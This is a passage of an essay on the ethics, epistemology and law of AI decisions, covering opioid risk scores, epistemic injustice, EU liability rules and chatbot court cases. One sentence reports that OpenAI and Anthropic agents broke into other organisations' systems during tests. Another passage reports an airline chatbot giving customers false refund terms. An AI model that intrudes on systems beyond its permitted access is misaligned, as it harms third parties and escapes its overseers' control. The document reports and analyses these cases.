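BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation, notes that Article 86 doesn't apply where the GDPR already gives a right to an explanation. BEUC wants regulators to interpret Article 86 in line with the Court's ruling, so that explanations must give people enough information to recognise a breach of the law and complain about it.

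Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it may have little effect yet. Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that an amendment in July left the Act's general starting date unchanged but postponed the requirements for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. The amended EU AI Act doesn't list Article 86 among the postponed provisions, but it does postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk, and Article 86 covers only high-risk systems. People therefore probably can't rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

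Even after that date, the Act will generally not apply to high-risk systems that were already on the market, unless their design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. Before the amendment passed, Soares (2026) warned in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* that some of the most sensitive systems could permanently escape the law this way.

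### Being heard as well as informed

A bank could fully explain a refusal and still ignore everything the applicant says in reply. Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) gives philosophers a vocabulary for this kind of wrong. Epistemic injustice is a wrong done to someone in her capacity as a knower.

Fricker describes two forms of epistemic injustice. In testimonial injustice, a hearer gives a speaker too little credibility because of prejudice. Her main example comes from the novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, in which a white jury doesn't believe Tom Robinson, a black man who is telling the truth. In hermeneutical injustice, people lack the shared concepts they need to understand an experience or explain it to others. Before doctors recognised postnatal depression, women who had it often felt ashamed, believing they had failed as mothers, and neither they nor their doctors could say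 what was wrong.

Fricker also borrows the philosopher Edward Craig's distinction between sources of information and informants. If a guest arrives with a dripping umbrella, her host can infer that it is raining, which makes her a source of information, as a wet pavement would be. If she tells him that it is raining, she is an informant. It is fine to use people as sources of information, as doctors do when they take a blood sample. But treating a person only as a source, and giving no weight to what she says, denies her a role that people normally have in sharing knowledge.

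An algorithm that scores people from their records uses them as sources of information. They are also treated as informants only if what they say can still affect the decision.

### Opioid risk scores in the United States

NarxCare, the system that flagged a woman because of her pets' prescriptions, is the case philosophers have studied most closely here. Its maker, Bamboo Health, designed it to help limit overdoses and the misuse of opioids, which are strong painkillers. It uses the databases in which US states record prescriptions for controlled drugs. Estimates of its reach vary. Wang, Stofer and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring*, count more than 20 states using it, while *The Rise of Clinical Decision Support Algorithms in Pain Management 2009–2024* says that 52 of 54 US monitoring programmes have adopted it.

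NarxCare shows doctors and pharmacists three "Narx Scores", for narcotics, sedatives and stimulants, and a separate overdose risk score from 0 to 999. According to *Exploration of Overdose Risk Score and Postoperative Complications*, the overdose score takes into account doses, overlapping prescriptions, and the number of pharmacies and prescribing doctors.

Other sources give a more worrying list. In *Dosing Discrimination*, the legal scholar Jennifer Oliva writes that Bamboo Health admits to using court records and histories of sexual trauma, among other things. Pozzi (2023), in *Automated opioid risk scores*, relies on Oliva's work and adds how far patients travel and how they pay. But in September 2023, after Pozzi's article appeared, the company published technical documentation for the overdose score. Wang and colleagues report that it describes features drawn from prescriptions, such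 as doses and the numbers of prescribers and pharmacies. The accounts may differ because the earlier ones cover everything the platform could collect and the documentation covers only what the overdose score uses, but outsiders can't easily check this.

The documentation also says that the overdose score comes from logistic regression, a simple method that adds up weighted features and converts the sum into a probability. The company developed it by comparing more than 5,000 people who had died of accidental overdoses with 500,000 patients who hadn't. Its makers can follow a model this simple, so it is opaque, like COMPAS, mainly because the company keeps important parts secret. Doctors can see a patient's prescriptions beside the scores, but not exactly how the prescriptions produced them.

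Wang and colleagues tried to rebuild the NarxCare score from its published description, using California's prescription database and a large set of insurance claims. The company reports a precision of 0.75, meaning that three in four flagged patients are real cases. The rebuilt models reached between 0.01 and 0.32, or at best about one in three. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't a fair test of NarxCare itself. The California data didn't record overdoses, so they had to predict which patients would receive medication for opioid addiction. Only about 1% did, and precision tends to fall when an outcome is rare. Their result shows that nobody outside the company can confirm its figure from what it has published, though the figure may still be right.

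*External Validation of Epic's Risk of Opioid Abuse and Overdose Model* (2026) independently tested another product, a score built into Epic's electronic health records, and its results suggest caution. The score ranked patients by risk well (an AUC of about 0.82), but it missed most of those who went on to have a problem, and only about 7% of the patients it rated high-risk had one.

### What happened to patients

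The woman with the pets, whom Pozzi calls Kathryn, had endometriosis, which caused severe abdominal pain. A hospital gave her opioids for it, then discharged her a few days later without explanation, although she was still unwell. Her gynaecologist also stopped treating her. She had not known that she had a risk score, let alone a very high one. If someone had asked her about the prescriptions, she could have quickly cleared up the mistake.

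KFF Health News' *Artificial Intelligence May Influence Whether You Can Get Pain Medication* describes how Elizabeth Amirault went to an Indiana hospital in severe pain in 2022. She recalls a nurse practitioner telling her, "Your Narx Score is so high, I can't give you any narcotics." She had undergone several operations and seen many doctors, which she believes counted against her. Seeing many doctors can be a sign that someone is collecting prescriptions to misuse them, but seriously ill people see many doctors too.

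These accounts are credible, but there are too few of them to show how often such things happen. The broader evidence is mostly about the databases rather than the scores. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention says prescription data has led doctors to dismiss patients, and Pozzi cites a study that found an increase in refusals and dismissals linked to the monitoring programmes. A doctor afraid of prosecution might have refused the same patients after reading their prescription records alone. To find out how much harm the scores add, researchers could compare clinics that see only the records with clinics that also see the scores.

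Bamboo Health says that the scores should support medical decisions, not replace them, and that nobody should refuse a patient medication because of a score alone. By that standard, the nurse practitioner in Amirault's account misused the system. Bamboo Health (2021) also cites a peer-reviewed study that found NarxCare useful as an initial screening tool. Pain News Network's *Petition Asks FDA to Take NarxCare Off the Market* describes the study, which covered nearly 1,500 patients in Ohio and Indiana and found the scores 86.5% accurate in identifying those at low risk. The study compared the scores with a standard questionnaire about drug use, so it didn't test whether they predict overdoses. A tool that identifies low-risk patients well may still be wrong about many of the patients it flags as high-risk.

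The company's instructions also give doctors little protection. Pozzi notes that a doctor who prescribes opioids to a flagged patient could be labelled an overprescriber and even lose her licence. Even if she takes that risk, a pharmacy or an insurer could still refuse the prescription because of the score. The doctor officially makes the decision, but she has strong reasons to follow the score whatever the patient tells her.

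### Which injustice this is

Pozzi argues that patients like Kathryn suffer hermeneutical injustice. In her view, the system has an unearned epistemic privilege, because it helps establish what "high risk of misuse" means and people can hardly contest it. This makes it harder for doctors and patients to understand and discuss what is happening. The disadvantages fall mostly on groups that already struggle to be heard, such as chronically ill people and minorities. She calls the process "automated hermeneutical appropriation", in which an automated system settles the meaning of shared concepts without human oversight.

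The argument is a good account of how a risk score can change a conversation between doctor and patient. A doctor who sees a high-risk score may take the patient's request for painkillers as further evidence of addiction, and may become more suspicious the more urgently she describes her pain.

It is less clear that Kathryn lacked a concept. Women with postnatal depression had no words for their condition, but Kathryn could have said, "Those drugs were for my pets." She didn't know a score existed, and nobody asked her about it. Amirault apparently understood quite well why her score was high, but that didn't help her. Their cases look at least as much like testimonial injustice, or like being treated as a mere source of information. New concepts wouldn't have helped either woman much, but a rule requiring clinicians to tell patients about a high score and ask for their side before refusing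 treatment might have. Under such a rule, an explanation would be useful mainly because it gives the patient something to answer.

### Whether a machine can commit the wrong

On Fricker's account, testimonial injustice requires a hearer who gives a speaker less credibility because of prejudice. NarxCare doesn't hear patients, so it can't disbelieve them. Fricker regards hermeneutical injustice as purely structural, so it has no perpetrator even when only people are involved. A machine can therefore contribute to either injustice without committing it.

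People and institutions can still be at fault. A clinician who won't listen to a patient because of her score wrongs her directly. Bamboo Health chose what to count and what to keep secret, and the states that adopted the system could have required independent tests and a way for patients to correct their records.

Language models are a harder case because they do take people's words as input. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues reported in 2024 that several models judged speakers of African American English more harshly than speakers of standard American English who said the same thing, matching them with less prestigious jobs and being more likely to convict them in hypothetical criminal trials. If a welfare office used such a model to decide which complaints deserve a reply, some people would get less of a hearing because of how they write, just as they would from a prejudiced clerk. Whether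 the model itself is prejudiced depends on whether it has attitudes, but the office would be responsible for using it either way.

Jackie Kay, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Shakir Mohamed discuss such systems more generally in *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (2024), where they describe four kinds of injustice. In one, a model amplifies testimonial injustice by repeating the prejudices in its training data, for example by describing patients with chronic pain as drug seekers because many texts do. In another, the perpetrator is clearly a person, who deliberately uses a model to discredit others, for instance by fabricating statements in their name.

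The other two kinds are hermeneutical. A model may misrepresent experiences it has little data about, and it may give some groups worse access to knowledge than others, especially speakers of languages that are rare in its training data. A patient who asks about opioids in such a language may get a poorer answer than her neighbour gets in English, and neither is likely to notice the difference.

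## Legal liability when the cause of an error is hidden

A patient who has received an explanation and an apology may still have medical bills. To make someone else pay them, she normally has to prove that this person or company was at fault or sold a defective product, that she suffered harm, and that the fault or defect caused the harm. Many courts require her to show that each of these is more likely true than not.

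The patient whose melanoma scored 1% can easily prove the harm. But she can't see how the model reached that score, so it is hard for her to show that the model had a flaw, or that the flaw lowered her score. The miss alone doesn't prove a flaw, because even an excellent model misses some melanomas.

Statistics can help a patient whose melanoma was missed. In the clinic that left 800 low-scoring moles alone, the badly calibrated model missed 48 melanomas, while a model as good as its maker claimed would have missed 8. If hers was one of the 48, there is a 40 in 48 chance (83%) that the better model would have caught it. Had the clinic's model missed only 14, the chance would be 6 in 14 (43%), and she would probably lose. So would the other 13 patients, even though the flaw harmed six of the 14. Courts are often reluctant to decide a case on a statistic alone. She is also unlikely to have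 these numbers, because only the clinic or the developer could have collected them.

When the European Commission proposed new liability rules in 2022, it warned that people harmed by AI could face very high up-front costs and much longer proceedings than other claimants, which might deter them from claiming.

### One missed melanoma under three rules

Suppose almost none of the model's training photographs came from the type of camera the clinic uses, so the model underrates melanomas in the clinic's pictures. The patient sues the developer without knowing this.

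If the law requires fault and the patient bears the usual burden of proof, she has to show what a careful developer would have done differently and that this would have raised her score. The developer produces good test results from three hospitals, and she has no evidence to counter them. A claim against the dermatologist would probably fail too, since most competent colleagues would have followed the score.

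A law can still require fault but presume that the developer was at fault and that this fault caused the harm. To avoid liability, the developer then has to prove that it took reasonable care over cameras, or that her mole would have scored 1% anyway.

Under strict liability, the developer's care doesn't matter. But a product usually still has to be defective, so the injured person has to prove that the model was less safe than it should have been.

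| What really happened | Fault, usual burden | Fault, presumed | Strict liability for defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer carelessly ignored cameras | She probably loses | She probably wins | She wins if she can prove the defect |
| The developer took all reasonable care, but the model was defective | She loses | She loses if the developer can prove its care | She wins if she can prove the defect |
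| The model was sound, and hers was one of the 8 expected misses | She loses | She loses if the developer can prove its care | She loses |

A legislature could go further and make developers pay for every missed melanoma, which would also help the patient in the last row. Strict liability that covers only defects doesn't solve her problem, because when the system is opaque, a defect can be as hard to prove as fault.

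### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) combines strict liability for defects with presumptions that help the claimant. It replaces a 1985 directive and explicitly counts software as a product, except for free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Judges assessing this must consider any ability the product has to keep learning after its sale.

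The patient's claim against the developer could go as follows:

1. She presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, such as her medical records, the score and an expert's opinion.
2. The court orders the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as its test results for different cameras. The order has to be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. It can also require the developer to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand.
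3. If the developer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the model was defective. It also does so if she shows that the model broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or that an obvious malfunction caused the damage.
4. Once the defect is established, the court presumes that it caused her harm if the harm is typical of such a defect.
5. If she still faces excessive difficulties because of technical or scientific complexity, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided she shows that what it presumes is likely.
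6. The developer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

The fifth step becomes important if the developer can disclose only millions of weights that nobody can interpret. Because the model is opaque, the developer may be unable to show that something other than a defect lowered the score. This gives developers a good reason to keep records and build models they can investigate.

The fifth step might still do little for claimants, because the Directive doesn't define "likely". If judges take it to mean "more likely than not", the presumption will add little in countries where that is already the standard of proof.

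Earlier rulings suggest that statistics could be enough to show a defect. Mondaq's *Defective by design* describes a 2015 case about pacemakers and implanted defibrillators, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that a device could count as defective because its product group failed unusually often, without proof that the particular device was faulty. This reasoning resembles reliabilism and shares its generality problem, because the mole model may perform very well across Europe but poorly at one clinic.

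A developer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge at the time. This brings back part of the epistemic condition, but the test is what anyone could have discovered, not what the developer knew. A company that never tested its model with another common camera could hardly use this defence. Member states may keep existing rules that exclude the defence, or exclude it for specific kinds of product if this serves the public interest.

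The Directive also prevents a manufacturer that controls the software updates from escaping liability by showing that a later update introduced the defect. The manufacturer can't exclude its liability to the patient by contract, and it doesn't owe her less because the dermatologist also made a mistake. The right to compensation normally expires after 10 years, or after 25 if the injury takes a long time to appear, as a missed cancer may.

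The Directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that people don't use exclusively for work, and the loss of private data. The woman whose loan the bank wrongly refused would get no compensation for the refusal. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) likewise says that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand is liable without fault if the agent injures somebody, but not if it loses them money.

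### Old products, late laws and a withdrawn proposal

The new rules apply to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", which would have left products launched on 9 December under neither directive, because the old one covers only products launched before that date. A correction in May 2026 fixed this. A mole model placed on the market before 9 December remains under the old directive, which doesn't have the new rules on disclosure and presumptions.

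Member states have until 9 December 2026 to turn the Directive into national law, and it is unclear how many will meet that deadline. In a country that misses it, the patient generally can't enforce the Directive directly against a private company, though judges have to interpret existing national law in line with the Directive as far as they can.

The Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have kept the requirement of fault but let courts presume, under certain conditions, that the defendant's fault had caused the AI system's output. According to the think tank cep, it did not cover claims in which an AI system had only provided information for a decision. The dermatologist's patient would probably not have benefited, since a doctor decided what to do about her mole.

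In its 2025 work programme, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. The withdrawal left claims against those who use AI, such as hospitals and employers, mostly to national law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament are split over whether to revive AI liability rules.

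### Passing on what an AI system says

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. That day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that customers could apply within 90 days of buying a ticket, even if they had already travelled. But according to a page linked in the reply, the airline didn't accept applications after travel. Moffatt booked flights between Vancouver and Toronto and applied within a week, but got no refund.

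In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, which it called "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, and that Moffatt had no duty to check one part of the site against another. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

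The tribunal applied the ordinary law of negligent misrepresentation, and Moffatt had the burden of proof. Nobody had to find out why the chatbot gave the wrong answer, because a screenshot showed what it had said and the airline's page showed it was false. Air Canada provided no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been, so the tribunal accepted Moffatt's figure. Opacity is much less of an obstacle when anyone can see that the output is wrong. The ruling also supports treating such a chatbot's statements as the company's own, though a small claims decision has limited weight elsewhere.

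Lawyers who file citations invented by a chatbot have an even weaker excuse, since they can look a case up before citing it. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Damien Charlotin had found 2,334 cases with invented material by late November 2026. *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) estimated the total at 712 at the end of 2025. But the number of new cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 376 in the third, which Charlotin mostly credits to better models and tools.

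Charlotin's database includes only matters that a court or tribunal has addressed, so the total number of invented citations must be higher. Judges often just warn people who represent themselves, while lawyers may have to pay thousands of dollars. In May 2026 Georgia's Supreme Court barred a prosecutor from appearing before it for six months. Judges and arbitrators can also rely on invented citations. A court in Quebec annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on authorities that didn't exist.

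These sanctions are based on fault, and courts can consider how much each person contributed. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes how a Delaware judge found that three lawyers had breached professional rules over a brief but fined only two of them. The third had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors, much as Kiener suggests people might.

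### Chatbots and agents in American courts

Strict product liability doesn't normally apply to services, and American courts haven't settled whether a chatbot is a product. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI chatbot a product* describes *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a mother sued after her 14-year-old son, who she says was addicted to the company's chatbots, killed himself. In 2025 a federal court in Florida let her product liability claims proceed. Ideas and expressions usually don't count as products, but according to the National Law Review, the court treated the chatbot as one because her claims concerned specific design features.

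The most important rulings of 2026 on harm from chatbots have been procedural. A California court is now handling together about a dozen product liability cases over ChatGPT. In April a federal judge let another suit go ahead, which alleges that ChatGPT confirmed a man's delusion that his mother was spying on him, before he killed her and himself (The Answer San Diego, *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). Neither step establishes that ChatGPT caused a death. In October, eight state attorneys general filed their own suits against OpenAI (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

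Causation is hard to prove here for a different reason than in the melanoma case. Chat logs show exactly what the model wrote, and a court can order the company to hand them over, but it is difficult to show what the user would have done without those messages. OpenAI also disputes that it could have foreseen the harm. In a case about a mass shooting at Florida State University, it argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

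The EU's Product Liability Directive classes software as a product, but its preamble excludes information. A European who delayed treatment because a chatbot told her that her mole was harmless might therefore have to argue that her claim concerns defective software rather than just false information.

The most important ruling on AI agents came in August 2026 from the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. According to Techdirt, the court's view was that a person, not an AI agent, "accesses" a computer under the federal hacking law. This fits Matthias's assumption that a machine can't be responsible, but courts must still decide which person accessed the computer. The user, the developer and the company running the agent may each blame the others.

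The EU's Directive may not cover harm that an AI agent causes during testing. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have had agents break into other organisations' systems during tests. Under the Directive, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. The Directive also compensates only natural persons, so a company whose servers an agent attacked cannot claim under it.

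### Paying without being to blame

The sanctions on lawyers and the ruling against Air Canada follow the idea of culpable ignorance. The Product Liability Directive is closer to Kiener's strict answerability. The directive mainly provides for compensation. Its disclosure rules also require a company to give something like an account of what happened, but only when the company is being sued.

Under strict liability, a court can order a developer to pay for harm caused by a hidden defect without finding that anyone did wrong. This makes the responsibility gap less urgent, because an injured patient can get treatment and replace her lost income while philosophers still disagree about blame. The gap remains for those who think somebody deserves blame. Strict liability may also leave carelessness undiscovered, because the court doesn't have to look for it.

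### Whether liability deters useful systems

Developers can object that they can't prevent errors they can't foresee. If they are right, making them pay for such errors would raise prices without making anyone safer, and might keep useful systems off the market.

But a company can often plan for a rate of errors, as the clinic could for its 8 expected misses. Suppose a model assesses 100,000 people a year, and its defects lead to 20 successful claims of €150,000 each. The claims cost €3 million, or €30 per person assessed. The company can insure against this cost and include it in its price. If hospitals won't pay the extra €30, the model may not be worth the harm it does. Liability also gives a company a reason to look for faults it doesn't yet know about.

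This reply is weaker for new kinds of system, because insurers have no record from which to estimate the rate. A Green member of the European Parliament, whom Stanciuc quotes, remarked that nobody calls a phone charger innovative if it explodes in your house. That is a fair answer to companies that think novelty excuses harm, but engineers have long known why chargers explode, so the comparison doesn't help much with dangers nobody has discovered. Somebody still has to bear the cost of the harm those dangers cause, and a developer, unlike an injured patient, can usually spread it over many customers.

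The objection is more convincing when the law treats a machine more strictly than the people it replaces. Suppose doctors working alone would miss 12 melanomas through no fault of their own, and a model would miss 8. If the developer had to pay for all 8 and the doctors for none of the 12, the hospital might keep the doctors as the cheaper option, and four more melanomas would be missed. The Directive mostly avoids this by requiring a defect, since a sound model's expected misses normally don't show that it is defective. But those 8 patients may then get no compensation. A public fund could compensate them without discouraging anyone from using the better model. New Zealand's accident compensation scheme already covers many injuries from medical treatment, regardless of who was at fault.

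## Whether the ethics or the epistemology of AI comes first

Philosophers of AI disagree about whether people can work out what to believe about a system's output before they consider what would be right or harmful. A similar question arises in law. A court usually settles what happened before it decides who is legally responsible, but its standard of proof already reflects a judgment about which mistakes are worse. Criminal courts demand much stronger proof than civil ones because convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one.

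### A map of six concerns

The 2016 survey by Mittelstadt and colleagues is still the usual starting point. This table gives new examples of its three epistemic concerns, its two ethical concerns, and traceability, which is both epistemic and ethical.

| Concern | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inconclusive evidence | The output is only probable, or depends on a mere correlation | A doctor treats a score of 89% as a certain diagnosis |
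| Inscrutable evidence | People can't see how the data led to the output | Nobody can say what in the photograph raised the score |
| Misguided evidence | The data are flawed, so the conclusions are too | Nearly all the training photographs show pale skin |
| Unfair outcomes | An action treats some people worse than others | Guards follow customers whom a camera system flags |
| Transformative effects | Algorithms change people's privacy, their autonomy or how they see themselves | People stop looking up their symptoms because insurers may be profiling them |
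| Traceability | It is hard to find the cause of a harm and who is responsible for it | Three companies blame each other's software for a missed melanoma |

Tsamados, Aggarwal and colleagues updated the survey in *The Ethics of Algorithms*, keeping 118 of the 4,891 papers their search found. They concluded that the six concerns were still a useful way to organise the debate, though their own research group had proposed them. The Council of Europe's *Common ethical challenges in AI* uses some of the same headings.

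Pozzi and Durán object that in work of this kind, epistemology informs ethics but never the reverse. A flaw in the evidence leads to an ethical problem, but the ethical problem never leads anyone to reconsider what they should believe. For example, Mittelstadt and colleagues write that an ethical evaluation can "focus solely on the action itself". The one-way approach is still common. *AI ethics in hospitality and tourism*, a 2026 review, describes many of the ethical issues it found as "epistemic failures that subsequently produce ethical harm".

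This criticism of the map is a little harsh, because a list of concerns can leave out a connection without denying that it exists. Pozzi and Durán also grant that Mittelstadt and colleagues don't think epistemology is free of values, but object that the map has no "loop back" from ethics once the system has produced its output.

### Reasons to put epistemology first

Durán and Jongsma hold that the epistemology of algorithms is "prior to, and at the basis of" their ethics. For example, a doctor isn't morally justified in giving a treatment unless she reliably knows that it is likely to help. They complain that many ethicists base their objections on the assumption that nobody can justifiably believe the output of an opaque system. If the assumption is false, those objections fail, and nobody has examined the ethical problems that remain when the output is well supported.

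Many ethical problems with AI do not come from opacity. Durán and Jongsma discuss a system that ranks treatments by how much they lengthen patients' lives. A patient who would rather suffer less than live longer may never hear about the treatment that suits her. They point out that a perfectly transparent system would have the same fault if it offered her only one treatment. They propose a list of suitable treatments, with the risks and side effects of each, for her to discuss with her doctor.

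However, the claim that action requires justified belief needs careful wording. A dermatologist who rightly removes a mole that is probably harmless needs a justified belief about the risk, not about the diagnosis. If a patient will die within the hour without treatment, a doctor may even try a treatment with hardly any evidence behind it, as long as she has good reason to believe that waiting is worse. So acting rightly seems to require some justified belief, but we can't tell which until we know what is at stake.

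Babushkina goes further with a position she calls "ethics-through-epistemology". She wants to show that the moral norms for using AI depend on epistemic ones. For instance, it would be wrong for a parent to adopt an animal just because the classifier that relies on snow labels it a dog, since that output isn't a good reason to believe it is one. She regards the map of six concerns as an applied tool for policy and audits, whereas she is looking for a systematic account of why ethics depends on epistemology here.

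Babushkina's own argument suggests that ethics and epistemology depend on each other. Epistemology can't explain why it is wrong to expose a child to a wolf. She argues that people must examine an AI output before acting on it because others are vulnerable to the decision. Someone who uses the same classifier to sort holiday photographs hardly has such a duty, so ethics helps determine how much checking a person has to do.

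### The patient who refuses blood

Pozzi and Durán use the case of a patient who rejects blood transfusions to show how ethics can change what a doctor should believe. An AI system diagnoses a melanoma, recommends chemotherapy and gives a good explanation. They assume that the doctor cannot confirm or dispute any of this. At first she seems justified in both believing and following the recommendation. Then she learns that the patient would refuse the transfusion he may need if chemotherapy makes him anaemic.

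She could ignore the recommendation, but then he might get no treatment, which would also harm him. Pozzi and Durán would instead enter his values into the system so it can produce a new recommendation, such as surgery.

An obvious objection is that the patient's values change what the doctor should do but not what she should believe, since his tumour is the same whether or not he accepts blood. Pozzi and Durán can agree about the tumour, because their reply concerns her belief about treatment. She is still justified in believing that chemotherapy is the best treatment "biologically speaking", but no longer that it is the "overall best" treatment for him, because health involves more than biology.

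This reply is correct, but it proves less than they want. A claim about what is best for him overall is partly a claim about what he values, so information about his values is relevant to it. Similarly, a waiter who learns that a guest is a vegetarian should stop believing that the steak is the best dish for her. Explaining this doesn't require a new theory of knowledge, and even a purist, who thinks that only evidence of truth affects justification, can accept it.

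The reply may also concede too much about biology. Suppose that, among patients who accept transfusions, 70% survive for five years after chemotherapy and 60% after surgery. Suppose also that 30% of those who have chemotherapy need a transfusion, and that only 30% of them would survive without one. For a patient who refuses blood, the chance of surviving after chemotherapy is then

0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 30% = 58%.

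If the surgery doesn't require a transfusion, it now gives him the better chance, so the doctor should stop believing that chemotherapy is best for him, even biologically. His refusal matters here as a fact that helps predict what will happen to him. Tsamados and colleagues similarly note that systems that predict patients' outcomes from vital signs leave out their will to live, which can affect those outcomes. With these numbers, the recommendation was reliable for most patients but not for those who refuse blood, which is the generality problem again.

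So the case shows that a system shouldn't call a treatment "best" without knowing what the patient would accept, but it doesn't establish that ethics regulates epistemology in any deep sense. Whether the system or the doctor should take the patient's wishes into account is a separate question. If the system gave a list of treatments, as Durán and Jongsma recommended in their earlier article, the doctor could cross out chemotherapy and discuss surgery. Pozzi and Durán worry that some systems leave doctors too little authority to do this, as opioid risk scores seem to. They add that the patient suffers an epistemic injustice when a system can't take account of his values.

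Restoring the doctor's authority looks like a better solution than programming every patient's values into the system. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* notes that a pianist and a teacher will have different views of a treatment that may make their fingers swell, and calls it a fundamental challenge to build such preferences into systems that advise doctors. Patients may also not know what they prefer until somebody talks them through the options. Pozzi and Durán say that working out how to extend the one-way approach is beyond their article's scope.

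### Giving both fields equal weight

Russo and colleagues call their framework "epistemology-cum-ethics" ("cum" is Latin for "with") to signal that both parts are equally important. They want the people who design, introduce, use and assess an AI system to make their values explicit at each stage, so that everyone involved can inspect them. They write from the designers' point of view because designers can prepare for such inspection before anything goes wrong.

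The framework first shifts attention from the output to the process behind it. A patient who wonders whether to trust the 89% can't check the number, but somebody can find out where the photographs came from, who labelled them, what the designers did about skin types rare in the data, and how the clinic uses the scores. In an early draft, Russo and colleagues base this step on computational reliabilism and Kathleen Creel's account of transparency.

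They describe the aim as a "glass box". One of them, Schliesser (2026), writes in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* that a network can be useful for gaining knowledge even if nobody can follow it. Physicists had already been using Monte Carlo simulations, which rely on random numbers, although some were impossible to follow in practice. So people most need to see how others made and tested the model, even though "glass box" sounds like a demand to see inside it.

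The framework also widens the circle of people who assess the system. For this, Russo and colleagues turn to argumentation theory, which studies how people support and challenge claims. One common argument is that a claim is acceptable because an expert asserts it. The philosopher Douglas Walton proposed six critical questions for testing such arguments. Applied to the mole model, they would be roughly these:

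1. Expertise: how good is the model at recognising melanomas?
2. Field: did its makers train and test it on moles and patients like these?
3. Opinion: what exactly did it produce, a probability or a recommendation to take a biopsy?
4. Trustworthiness: have its makers been honest about its errors, and would they lose money by admitting more?
5. Consistency: do dermatologists and other models agree with it?
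6. Evidence: what tests support the output?

The answers to these questions can expose ethical failures, even though most of the questions look purely epistemic. For example, someone who asks about the field may discover that the makers neglected to collect pictures of dark skin.

The person asking and the person answering may each be an expert or not, which makes four pairings. When a hospital's data scientist questions the developer, both are experts, and she can ask for the test results and recalculate the error rates. When a developer questions patients, only the developer is an expert, and he may learn things that aren't in his data. Talking to pet owners might have warned the makers of the opioid score that pets' prescriptions can appear under their owners' names. When a patient questions the developer, she probably can't judge the technical answers. When she questions the hospital's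 manager, perhaps neither of them understands the model, but the manager can still tell her who tested it and who paid for the tests.

The last two pairings are the hardest, because a layperson can't verify directly that a system is reliable. As Mussgnug and colleagues explain the framework, she has to rely on values instead. She can consider whether the makers designed the system with care and whether their professional and institutional incentives reward reliability. Either would be an indirect reason to believe the process is reliable.

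How much such reasons are worth depends on what else she knows. Imagine 100 diagnostic models, 60 from careful makers and 40 from careless ones. Suppose 48 of the careful makers' models work as advertised, and 12 of the careless makers' models do. A hospital manager who knows nothing about a model's maker should think it has a 60% chance of working. If she learns the maker was careful, the chance rises to 80%, and if careless, it falls to 30%. But once a good independent test at her own hospital has shown how often the model is right there, the maker's character adds little.

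Care is also easy to fake. If companies notice that buyers look for it, they will claim it in their brochures even if they are careless. Incentives are somewhat better evidence because a buyer can often read them in a contract. A company that has to refund the hospital when its error rate exceeds a stated limit has a reason to get the rate right.

People seem to consider character when they judge advisers. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) measured trust with a standard questionnaire that covers an adviser's integrity and benevolence as well as expertise. This shows what people pay attention to, but not whether paying attention to it leads them to reliable advisers.

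Others treat good character as part of being a trustworthy source, not merely as a sign of reliability. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) says that those who invite others to depend on them for knowledge should be sincere, honest and conscientious. Karnatak and colleagues' account of trustworthiness similarly combines competence with responsiveness to the needs of the people who depend on a source. On these views, a system can be reliable without being fully trustworthy.

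### Four ways for values to enter

The rival views are easier to compare if we separate the ways in which values can affect what people believe about an AI system.

Values can be part of the content of a claim. Unlike "this mole is a melanoma", the claim "surgery is the best treatment for him" is partly about what someone values, and so are many claims that a system is safe or fair. Anyone who wants to know whether such a claim is true has to consider values.

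Values can determine how much evidence is needed to accept a claim, as in the argument from inductive risk. *Ethical and social considerations of applying artificial intelligence in healthcare* applies this argument to the choice between false positives and false negatives. A disputed version of this idea, called encroachment, is that the stakes also affect whether a belief is justified.

Values influence the choice of question and data before there is any output to believe. Tsamados and colleagues mention algorithms used to manage the care of millions of American patients, which led to better care for white patients than for comparable black ones. Ziad Obermeyer's team had traced the problem in one such program to its use of predicted costs as a measure of how ill patients were. The health system had been spending less on black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program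 could predict costs accurately and still badly misjudge who needed help.

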